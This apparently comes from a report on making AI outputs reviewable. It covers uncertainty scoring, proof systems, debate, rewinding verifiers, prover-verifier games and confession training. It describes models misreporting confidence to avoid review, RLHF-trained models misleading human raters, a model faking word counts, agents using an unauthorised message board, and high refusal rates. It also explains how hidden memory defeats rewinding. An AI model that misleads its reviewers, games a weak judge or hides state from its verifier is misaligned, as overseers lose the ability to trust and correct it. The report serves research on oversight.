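A model that declines to answer a question may still make false claims in its response. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. It examined 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer and found that 23 made specific factual claims about related concepts. Of those 23, 11 contained something false. Similarly, a general warning on a report doesn't show which of its statements are doubtful.

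The producer should therefore record its doubts claim by claim. It can extend the six-part justification by listing for each claim a probability, the reason for any doubt, the evidence that would settle it and what remains unchecked, as in this table.

| Claim | Confidence | Reason for doubt | What would settle it | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site held 12,000 litres on 3 March. | 95% | The tank gauge may be inaccurate. | A gauge test | Delivery notes |
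| The limit that day was 10,000 litres. | 70% | Page 412 gives 15,000, but no signature is visible. | The permit register | Whether the regulator signed electronically |
| There were no other breaches. | 60% | The deadline for reporting a spill may run from an earlier date. | The wording of the reporting rule | Waste records |

The third finding holds only if both of the first two claims are true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. If the agent gave only this combined figure, the reviewer would have as much reason to test the gauge as to check the permit register, even though most of the doubt is about the permit.

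The reason for a doubt affects *r* in the formula, the probability that a review resolves it. A more capable model may quickly work out what the reporting rule means, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether the regulator signed an amendment, so somebody has to look in the register or ask. A claim whose evidence may soon disappear, as when only one employee remembers the tank level, should be checked first even if other claims are more doubtful.

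The record needs a separate entry for what the agent did not check, because these gaps may not affect the confidence score at all. An agent that never thought about the waste records has no particular doubt about them, and may give a high score to the claim that there were no other breaches. Software can fill in part of this entry by comparing the files supplied with the files the agent opened.

Each score also has to stay with its claim when the agent summarises its work. Otherwise later steps will treat a guess as fact.

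*KGHaluBench* (2026) similarly recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer explains how users can find reliable information themselves. A reviewer with many reports to examine may find "see the permit register for 3 March" more useful than a perfectly calibrated confidence of 70%.

### Producers that misreport their doubt

If doubtful outputs go to review, a producer can avoid review by claiming to be sure. An AI agent can end up doing this without intending to, because a company that dislikes delays may come to prefer whichever version understates its uncertainty the most.

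One remedy is to score the producer's stated confidence against what reviewers later find, using a rule that gives the producer its best expected score when it reports its true confidence. The *Brier score* does this by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose the producer's real chance of being right is 70%. If it says 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 99%, its expected score rises to about 0.29.

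The rule fails if avoiding review is worth more than the difference. If each review counts against the agent by another 0.1, honesty brings a total of 0.31, and claiming 99% becomes the better choice. An organisation that wants honest doubt should therefore not count a review against the producer unless the review finds a mistake that the producer failed to flag. (Training models to admit their own faults is a subject for a later section.)

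Scoring also depends on the random audits, because without them nobody learns whether the confident claims were right. In the earlier example, the reviewer audits 20 of the 920 outputs with high confidence, or one in 46. Each of those results should count 46 times in the producer's score. If they count only once, the producer can label doubtful claims as high confidence, so that reviewers rarely examine them, with almost no penalty to its score.

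The opposite strategy is to mark everything as doubtful, so that every mistake comes with a warning. This is as unhelpful as the uniform 92% at the start of this section, because the reviewer still has to choose at random what to check. The Brier score also penalises it. Stating 50% confidence in every output gets a penalty of 0.25 each time, while stating 92% when 92% are right gets an average penalty of about 0.07.

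Models differ in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024, were equally good at describing the subjects they were asked about. Llama declined more questions and gave false descriptions in 30% of cases, against about 59% for Gemma. But several more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4 (49.4%), declined around half of the questions, and the paper warns that this much caution can severely limit a model's usefulness.

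An organisation can also require the producer to rank its claims and name, say, the three in each report that are most likely to be wrong. This prevents the producer from flagging everything or claiming to be sure of everything. It could still fill the list with trivial doubts, such as the date of a delivery, so the ranking should also reflect how much depends on each claim. Because a ranking only compares claims within one report, the reviewer also needs the probabilities to see whether the whole report is worse than others, and to compare the storage limit in this report with the weakest claim in the next.

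## Letting a reviewer settle the matter by checking a small part

A doubt score can lead a reviewer to the right claim, but checking that claim may still take as long as redoing the work. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for ways to shorten such checks. In their *proof systems*, a *prover* argues for an answer and a *verifier*, usually with far less computing power, checks the argument. In some of these systems, the verifier is almost certain to catch a wrong answer after examining only a tiny part of the work, but these systems depend on conditions that ordinary reports often don't meet.

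### Answers that come with a certificate

A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer with a *certificate* showing that this particular answer is right. A separate program, the checker, takes the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly.

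Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,309 and 850 is 17. Its certificate is the pair of numbers 13 and −20, because

13 × 1,309 − 20 × 850 = 17.

The checker first confirms that 17 divides both numbers (1,309 is 17 × 77, and 850 is 17 × 50). It then confirms that 13 × 1,309 + (−20) × 850 = 17. Any number that divides both 1,309 and 850 also divides the left side, so it must divide 17 and can't be larger than 17. A program that wrongly reported 1 could not produce a certificate, because the left side is a multiple of 17 whatever whole numbers replace 13 and −20. The checker doesn't need to know how the program found its answer.

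*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library whose developers adopted this approach around 1995. One of its programs tests whether a network can be drawn on a page without lines crossing. The program returns such a layout if one exists, and otherwise returns a part of the network that can't be drawn without a crossing. An error goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong answer and the checker fails to reject the layout or part returned with it.

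The checker therefore has to be reliable. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats earlier advice that a checker should either be simple enough for people to see that it is correct or be formally proved correct.

In the compliance case, a signed entry in the permit register comes close to a certificate that the limit on 3 March was 15,000 litres. The rule and a document showing that the company broke it can often serve as a certificate of a breach. The claim that there were no other breaches has no such certificate. A certificate also covers only the question as entered. If the user meant 1,390 but typed 1,309, the checker would still accept 17, even though 17 does not divide 1,390.

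### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When no short certificate exists, two parties who disagree can do most of the searching for the error. Suppose two computers run the same calculation of 1,048,576 steps and get different results. Each gives the referee the top hash of a hash tree, which commits it to its *state* (all the values it holds) after every step. The referee would then notice if either computer later changed a state.

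The referee then asks both parties for their state after step 524,288. If the states match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they differ, it comes at that step or earlier. The referee keeps the half that contains the first disagreement and repeats the question at its midpoint, a procedure called *bisection*. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 rounds leave a single step, and the parties agree on the state before it but disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out that step and sees who is wrong.

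*Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) applies this search to blockchains. The verifier compares two hash trees from the top down, following the first branch that differs, until it reaches a single entry. In a related method from *Refereed Learning* (2025), a verifier asks two provers the questions it would otherwise put to a trusted source. When the provers first disagree, the verifier consults the source once, learns which prover is lying, and relies on the other from then on.

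The compliance agent's stock calculation would suit bisection well. Suppose the agent worked through 40 deliveries and withdrawals and ended with 12,000 litres, while the company's software ended with 9,500. In at most six rounds, the reviewer would find the first delivery or withdrawal that the two handled differently.

Bisection needs fixed states, repeatable steps and at least one honest party that has done the whole calculation correctly. Stock arithmetic has repeatable steps, but a language model's reasoning usually doesn't. Two sound analyses of the same file may differ in their first sentence, so finding where they first differ doesn't help locate an error. If both parties mistook page 412 for a draft, they would agree on the wrong limit and the referee would have no dispute to settle. Bisection saves work only for the referee, because someone else has to run the calculation a second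 time.

Debate can narrow a dispute more loosely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two models arguing over a large change to a program. The critic first says that one function returns a wrong value, then that one step inside it misuses a library, and finally that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program. However, the critic isn't guaranteed to pick the right point to dispute at each stage.

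### Checking a random sample

A reviewer with no opponent to point at the error can check parts of the work at random. Suppose a conclusion can be wrong only if at least a fraction *e* of its supporting answers are false. One random check misses the false answers with probability at most 1 − *e*, so *k* independent checks all miss with probability at most

(1 − *e*)ᵏ.

If *e* is 5%, 90 checks bring this just below 1%. The number of checks needed is the same for a thousand supporting answers as for a billion, but it rises quickly as *e* falls.

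| Share of answers that must be false | Checks needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The 99% is the chance of catching a wrong conclusion. The chance that a conclusion is right once it has passed also depends on how often the producer is wrong.

Whether a few checks are enough depends mostly on how many of the model's answers must be false for its conclusion to be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that people will accept if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If a model reports that two thirds of the papers meet this test when no majority does, it must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counted as support. A few random checks of those papers will probably expose this. If the model reports 50 papers out of 99,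 one misreported paper is enough to change the result, so the reviewer has to check all 50.

The same contrast appears in the compliance case. Suppose the agent examined 300 daily tank readings. If it concludes that the site was over its limit on most days and lists 200 such days, a reviewer who checks 17 of those days at random would very probably find an error if the conclusion were false. If it reports that the site was never over its limit, a single day over the limit makes the report wrong, and a reviewer who checks 90 of the 300 days at random has a 70% chance of missing it.

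Li and colleagues extend sampling to arguments with several layers, in which each supporting claim rests on further claims. The prover breaks a claim into parts, and its opponent either follows one part chosen at random or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the prover loses. Suppose an argument has three layers with 99 papers at each branch, and two thirds of the papers support the claim each time. If the conclusion is false, a random path has at least a 1/64 chance of ending at a false claim in the bottom layer. Checking about 300 paths gives a 99% chance of finding one, whereas a full check would cover 970,299 claims.

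The paper also proves that no protocol can use substantially fewer questions on such arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions.

A producer can sometimes make its work less sensitive to single errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when the errors are independent, but not when an agent makes the same mistake in most of its runs.

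### Rewinding the prover

Sampling protects the reviewer only if the prover has fixed its answers before it learns which ones the reviewer will check. Debate avoids this problem by relying on a second powerful model to argue for the truth, which is a strong assumption when nobody knows which models to trust. Chen and colleagues removed that assumption for some calculations, but their verifier must do much more work than a debate judge.

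*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work with *rewindable interactive proofs*. A verifier who controls the machine running an AI model can save the model's state, ask the model a question, and then restore it to its state before the question. In one of the paper's motivating examples, which closely resembles the compliance report, a model reads hundreds of pages of records and decides which laws a company broke.

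The model must follow a fixed procedure that consults an *oracle*, which is any source of answers the verifier can question but not look inside, such as a human expert or a database. The procedure must also be *robust*, meaning its output stays the same if up to a fraction *e* of the oracle's answers change.

The prover carries out the procedure and commits to a record of all the oracle's answers and every intermediate result. The verifier reads only a few positions in an encoded copy of this record to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. A few are enough because the encoding turns even a small change in the record into many differences. The verifier then picks some recorded answers at random and asks the oracle the same questions. If the output is wrong but follows from the record, more than a fraction *e* of the recorded answers must be false, so the sample will probably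 include one.

Rewinding stops a dishonest prover from inventing an answer to one question and then adjusting its next answer to fit. Before each question, the verifier restores the prover to the state it was in when it committed to the record. Each reply can then depend only on that saved state and the current question, so the prover's answers are fixed in advance even if it never wrote out the whole record.

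The paper's theorem is that an honest prover always convinces the verifier, while a dishonest one, however powerful, gets a false output accepted at most one time in three. Repeating the protocol makes that chance as small as needed. The number of questions to the oracle depends on *e* and the certainty required, not on the length of the procedure. After some one-off preparation, the verifier's other work depends mainly on the size of the input and output.

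Guan and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test how many questions a verifier needs to ask. Their oracle was a small image classifier that sees only six pixels of an image at a time, and the procedure accepted a digit if the classifier chose it in most of these views. They varied the number of views from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million. At every size, the verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. The number hardly changed because the sampling formula depends on the share of answers that would have to change to alter the result, which was about 31% at every size.

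Only the verifier saved time. At the largest size, it took about an eighth of the time needed to run the procedure directly, but the prover took about 60 times as long. The researchers chose 50 images on which the vote was fairly clear, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling views itself. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the procedure does more than count the answers, but the experiment tested neither case.

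The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent that can save a file elsewhere or leave a message for another agent could record the first question and read it after the restore. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had such a channel, an unauthorised message board. A reviewer would therefore have to restore the agent's whole environment along with the model. A later review is possible only if somebody kept the old model and a saved state to restart it from.

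Even with all this in place, the method would not have made the third finding robust, because that finding depends entirely on whether the amended permit was in force. The reviewer should check the permit register.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If one false step can ruin an argument, a skilled opponent might still find that step without relying on luck. Early hopes for debate rested on this, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that opponents often fail to find it. In debates about physics problems before human judges, dishonest debaters could build arguments whose fatal error was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was wrong. This is called the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

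The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It treats this claim as a fact, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. But the opponent can't say which ones are false, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

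Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a huge number that is known to have smaller factors that are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the opponent could explain why factoring is so hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

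Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 55%. A judge who rejects every such argument will reject many true conclusions.

The compliance agent could produce an obfuscated argument without meaning to. To support its claim that there were no other breaches, it might say that there were none in the first 300 pages and none in the last 300. A reviewer who suspects a missed breach still wouldn't know which half to read.

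Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead put the burden on the prover. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the opponent only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then name an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the opponent can win by giving many parts low probabilities, because the prover can't show which estimate is mistaken. However, a correct argument also loses if small changes in these probabilities would overturn it, so an honest prover has to find an argument that is less sensitive to them, which may not exist.

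This guarantee holds on average over many questions. The protocol of Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question, which matters more to a site manager who has only one case. The opponent in this protocol needs to know only how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in each part, not which part is false.

These results mostly concern opponents of similar ability. A much stronger reviewer may see a flaw that one equal to the producer would miss, so old obfuscated arguments may become easier to overturn as models improve. The stronger reviewer will still miss some flaws, though, because a problem such as factoring may be too hard for it as well.

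### When the verifier makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by both the person and the model. Most proof systems assume that the verifier makes none, which is unrealistic for a tired person. The person questions the model about a fixed claim, and each check that the claim passes adds evidence, provided the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. The person may also ask for explanations, but these don't count as evidence, however persuasive they are.

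The paper's main example is a conference schedule that a model labels as conflict-free. Suppose the schedule has to meet 200 requirements, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once. If it breaks only one, each random check has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the conflict. A reviewer would need 598 independent checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so it is easier to check all 200 requirements.

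Checks that catch more errors help only if the person carries them out properly. Suppose a check misses a false claim half the time even when done correctly, and the person does it correctly 90% of the time. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim gets through one check 55% of the time and all five of a series about 5% of the time. But a botched check can also reject a true claim. The person does all five correctly only 59% of the time, so a true claim could be rejected as often as 41% of the time. Adding checks therefore reduces the risk of accepting a false claim but increases the risk of rejecting a true one.

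Splitting a hard check into easy ones can reduce both risks. The paper compares two ways of checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The first is to multiply them again. This test is exact, but the example assumes a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. The second, *Freivalds' check*, multiplies the matrices by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. Each check takes much less arithmetic and misses a wrong product at most half the time. Under the paper's assumptions, five checks let a wrong product through at most 3.3% of the time and accept a correct one at least 91.1% of the time.

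These error rates are assumptions. If the assumed mental load of the full multiplication were halved, that method would be good enough too. No people took part in the paper's simulations. When a second model acted as the verifier, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

The paper also usefully suggests that reviewers can follow their suspicions when choosing most questions, as long as every round keeps a fixed chance of a check drawn at random from the complete list. A producer can then influence some of the questions but not all of them.

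An AI reviewer won't get tired, but the theory requires the reviewer's error rate to stay low whatever the producer writes. A model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong nearly every time about one kind of misleading answer, and repeating the check on those answers would add little.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is a very large certificate. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*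 (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but the reviewers didn't need to, because Lean would have rejected the proof if any step were false. Formal proof therefore works even when a single hidden error would invalidate the result, a case where sampling fails. Checking every step is practical because each one is tiny and a machine can check it.

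People still have to confirm that the proof rests only on accepted assumptions and that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The second task is much easier when somebody else has written the statement. Loeffler and Stoll had already written one for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as part of the larger project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). A reviewer can therefore compare the theorem with a statement that predates the proof.

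Five days after the first release, a shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent computer checks confirmed it too. At about 1,900 pages, this version is short enough that a group of mathematicians could study it to learn why the hypothesis is true, though it did not make the theorem any more certain in principle. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published two months earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued that understanding is the real goal of mathematics and that solving famous problems is only a proxy for it.

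A reviewer who only has to decide whether to overturn a theorem can stop once the check succeeds. They need to understand the proof if they want to know whether the method works elsewhere, or which other results would no longer hold if an assumption changed. Producers that deliver formal proofs should therefore also supply a readable account, and reviewers should not assume the computer checked that account.

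Other fields of mathematics are moving the same way. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it also stated its results fully in Lean.

A formal proof can't check whether the facts it starts from are true. Someone could write the third finding in Lean, with a limit of 10,000 litres and a tank reading of 12,000, and Lean would confirm that the site was over its limit. But the 10,000 figure is wrong, and the proof takes it as given. For legal or financial work, the producer can formalise the arithmetic and perhaps some of the rules, so that the reviewer can spend its time on the few facts the proof relies on.

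### Work that does not divide into checkable parts

Claims that something is absent are hard to check because one exception refutes them. A reviewer can check them if there is a list to work through, such as the 14 incident reports, and the reviewer can confirm that the list is complete. For an open-ended search, such as looking through thousands of emails for signs of bribery, there may be no such list.

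Some judgements depend on the whole case. Deciding whether a witness is honest, or which breach is the most serious, may require weighing many small details that matter only in combination. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. A reviewer can test such an expert, or a model with similar intuitions, on other cases with known answers, but this measures general reliability and doesn't show whether the present judgement is right.

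Errors can also lie in how the parts combine, as when a justification misleads through its choice of true statements. Barnes and Christiano had to add a separate question to their debates, which asked whether an answer's claims together supported it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

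For work like this, at least one reviewer should read the whole output and enough of the evidence to form an independent view. The producer can still separate out the calculations, quotations and dates that a machine can check, so that the reviewer has more time for the parts that need judgement.

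## Training models to produce reviewable outputs

A developer can instruct a model to name its assumptions and keep its calculations separate from its judgements, but habits learned in training may override the instruction. Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. If raters regularly miss some kind of error, training does little to discourage it. If they give lower ratings to answers that admit doubts, training encourages the model to leave the doubts out.

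### Rewarding answers that people approve

In an early demonstration that RLHF can teach models to mislead people, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) trained small models on two tasks. The models had to answer questions about long stories and argue for each answer, and they had to write programs. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs tended to write only a few simple tests. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

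| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' actual accuracy, but they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people had to rely on tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to find because the code was better organised.

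Later work has weakened part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the model being trained saw extracts too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the missing text does not fully explain the original results.

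Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. They still accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their corrections suggest that the incentive matters most when the grader cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who grades the compliance report without the 600 pages cannot tell which findings are correct, and so can reward only how well they read.

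A more recent experiment compared an imperfect grader with a reliable one. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical tasks, Luo and colleagues found that training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of completed tasks raised success without significantly increasing those failures.

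### A game between provers and a verifier

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to persuade, but it can make the work unreadable. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained on school mathematics and rewarded only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

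Their remedy was a *prover-verifier game*, which adapts a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, learning to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover trains on other problems. Its prompt tells it to be either helpful, by writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or misleading, by writing wrong ones that the verifier accepts.
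3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, then begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The prover's reward depends on its role and on how the verifier's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem.

| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Right, scores 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
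| Wrong, scores 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right or wrong, scores below average | −1 | −1 |

In compliance work, a misleading prover might learn to cite genuine but expired permits. The next verifier would learn to distrust findings that don't show which permit was in force, so the helpful prover would have to show it. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect solution from either prover. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game's stable outcomes have these properties if a prover can be any function, a condition real models can only approximate.

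In the experiments, new misleading provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than the starting model's and just as easy to check. However, it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to a later paper. This loss of accuracy is known as the *legibility tax*.

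The errors in the misleading prover's outputs also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though the researchers warn that this test had design flaws. A developer should therefore not use a misleading prover for real work, but could use one to train and test reviewers.

The experiments covered only school mathematics. The method needs problems with known answers, so a compliance agent would have to train on settled cases. It might then learn to write checkable accounts of permit limits, where the answer is clear, but not of disputed rules.

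### Separating the solver from the translator

One model may be bad at finding answers and explaining them at the same time, so Kim and Lee (2026) divide the work in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a *solver* only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. A misleading translator is given the correct answer and tries to write a convincing case for a wrong one.

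For a problem with correct answer *y* and a solution *s* from the solver, training tries to maximise the average of

½ [ *r*(*v*(*T*(*s*)), *same*) + *r*(*v*(*M*(*s*, *y*)), *wrong*) ].

Here *T*(*s*) and *M*(*s*, *y*) are the texts written by the faithful and misleading translators, and *v* is the verifier's score. *Same* is 1 if the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, and *wrong* is 1 if the misleading translator's answer is incorrect. The reward *r* is always higher for a translator that fulfils its role than for one that doesn't, and for translators that fulfil their role, *r* rises with *v*.

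On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same kind of models reached only 22.3%, but its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. Kim and Lee observed that the translated text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test it on people. Their results are therefore better evidence that translation preserves accuracy than that it makes errors easier to find.

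When the solver is wrong, the objective can also make its answer harder to overturn, because the faithful translator must keep the answer and is rewarded for making it convincing. In their experiments, Kim and Lee tried to correct this by penalising translations of wrong answers that scored above average, in proportion to the score. But any translation that scored below average received a fixed penalty of 2. With four attempts per problem, no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so even the most convincing version of a wrong answer received a smaller penalty than an unconvincing one. A developer could remove the fixed penalty in these cases and reward the translator for showing where the solution is weak.

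A translation counts as "faithful" here if it gives the same final answer as the solver, though it may have nothing to do with how the solver reached that answer. Suppose the compliance solver set page 412 aside because it saw no signature. The translator could write that the site was over its limit because the tank held 12,000 litres and the permit allowed 10,000. This explanation is easier to check than a rambling trace, but it leaves out the decision that caused the error. The translator also composed it after the fact, so a reviewer should not mistake it for the solver's own reasoning.

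The solver's original trace should therefore stay in the record beside the translation. This arrangement also lets a developer train the translator to write clearly without putting pressure on the solver's reasoning trace. A second model could compare the two texts before delivery and list any decision in the trace that the translation omits.

### Which reviewer should a model train against?

These games train a model to satisfy a weaker verifier, but the reviewer of an old report may be much stronger than its producer. The size of the verifier affects the result. Kirchner and colleagues got similar results with verifiers trained using between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation, but training was unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were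 accurate but hard to read. Poorly chosen training settings may explain these failures, but a misleading prover may also be better at predicting the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

Some evidence suggests that text written for a weak reader also helps more capable ones. For example, training a model against a small verifier made its solutions easier for people to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* ranked models by how much their reasoning traces helped two very small models. The ranking changed little when somewhat stronger models read the traces (correlations of 0.74 to 0.96). But it used only problems that the ranked models had solved, so it measures how well a trace guides a reader, which may differ from how well it exposes a mistake. The scores used for the ranking also helped predict how well weak monitors could verify traces in mathematics and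 logic, but less so when the reasoning depended on facts.

A stronger reviewer may also have less of an advantage than its ability suggests. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions and found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect. Better problem solvers were usually better checkers, but on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o sometimes offered no advantage over a model with 7 billion parameters. A readable solution can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues point out that prover-verifier games train for legible reasoning, whereas debate aims at true conclusions.

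The closest evidence on stronger reviewers comes from a test in which GPT-4 rated short portions of the misleading prover's solutions. In later rounds, at least one portion of a typical solution still scored very low, so GPT-4 could apparently detect flaws that the small verifier missed. The test did not show whether the game had made those flaws easier or harder for GPT-4 to find.

A direct experiment would train three copies of one producer: the first only for correctness, the second against a weak verifier, and the third against a verifier that is more capable or has better evidence. Researchers would give all three the same right and wrong conclusions to write up, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. Weak and strong reviewers would check the write-ups with a fixed budget. If training against the weak verifier helped only weak reviewers, developers would need a different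 method for work that stronger models will review. Researchers should also count false reversals, since a strong reviewer might distrust a simplified account of a sound answer.

Developers cannot train a model with a reviewer that does not exist yet, but they could describe that reviewer to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator, then use the model with a label describing a stricter evaluator than any in its training. In one test, a model judged whether a user's sums were correct, and its training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong ones. Each label described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without labels.

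The model learned to follow the label in only six of nine training runs, and the task was one-digit addition, which is very different from legal work. Still, a developer could label compliance examples by what the reviewer has, such as "reviewer has ten minutes and no permits" or "reviewer has the full file". After training, the developer could ask for reports written for a reviewer with the full file, the permit register and a more capable model.

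### Training a model to report its own faults

Rewarding a model for answers that please users can encourage it to hide shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty independently of the answer. After answering, the model is prompted to write a *confession* that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it did so, and any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

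Willison (2026) quotes Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, who compare training a model to confess to giving it an anonymous tip line on which it can report itself. The model keeps any reward it gained by misbehaving and earns more by reporting the misbehavior. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added false word counts to its sentences, then reported in its confession that the sentences did not meet the requirement.

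OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if half of the responses contained a violation, and 44% if only a tenth did.

In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge, and its answers became less accurate while its confessions became more accurate. Admitting the exploit was apparently easier than inventing a false account that the judge would believe. This is encouraging because a confession may show a later reviewer an error that the original grader missed.

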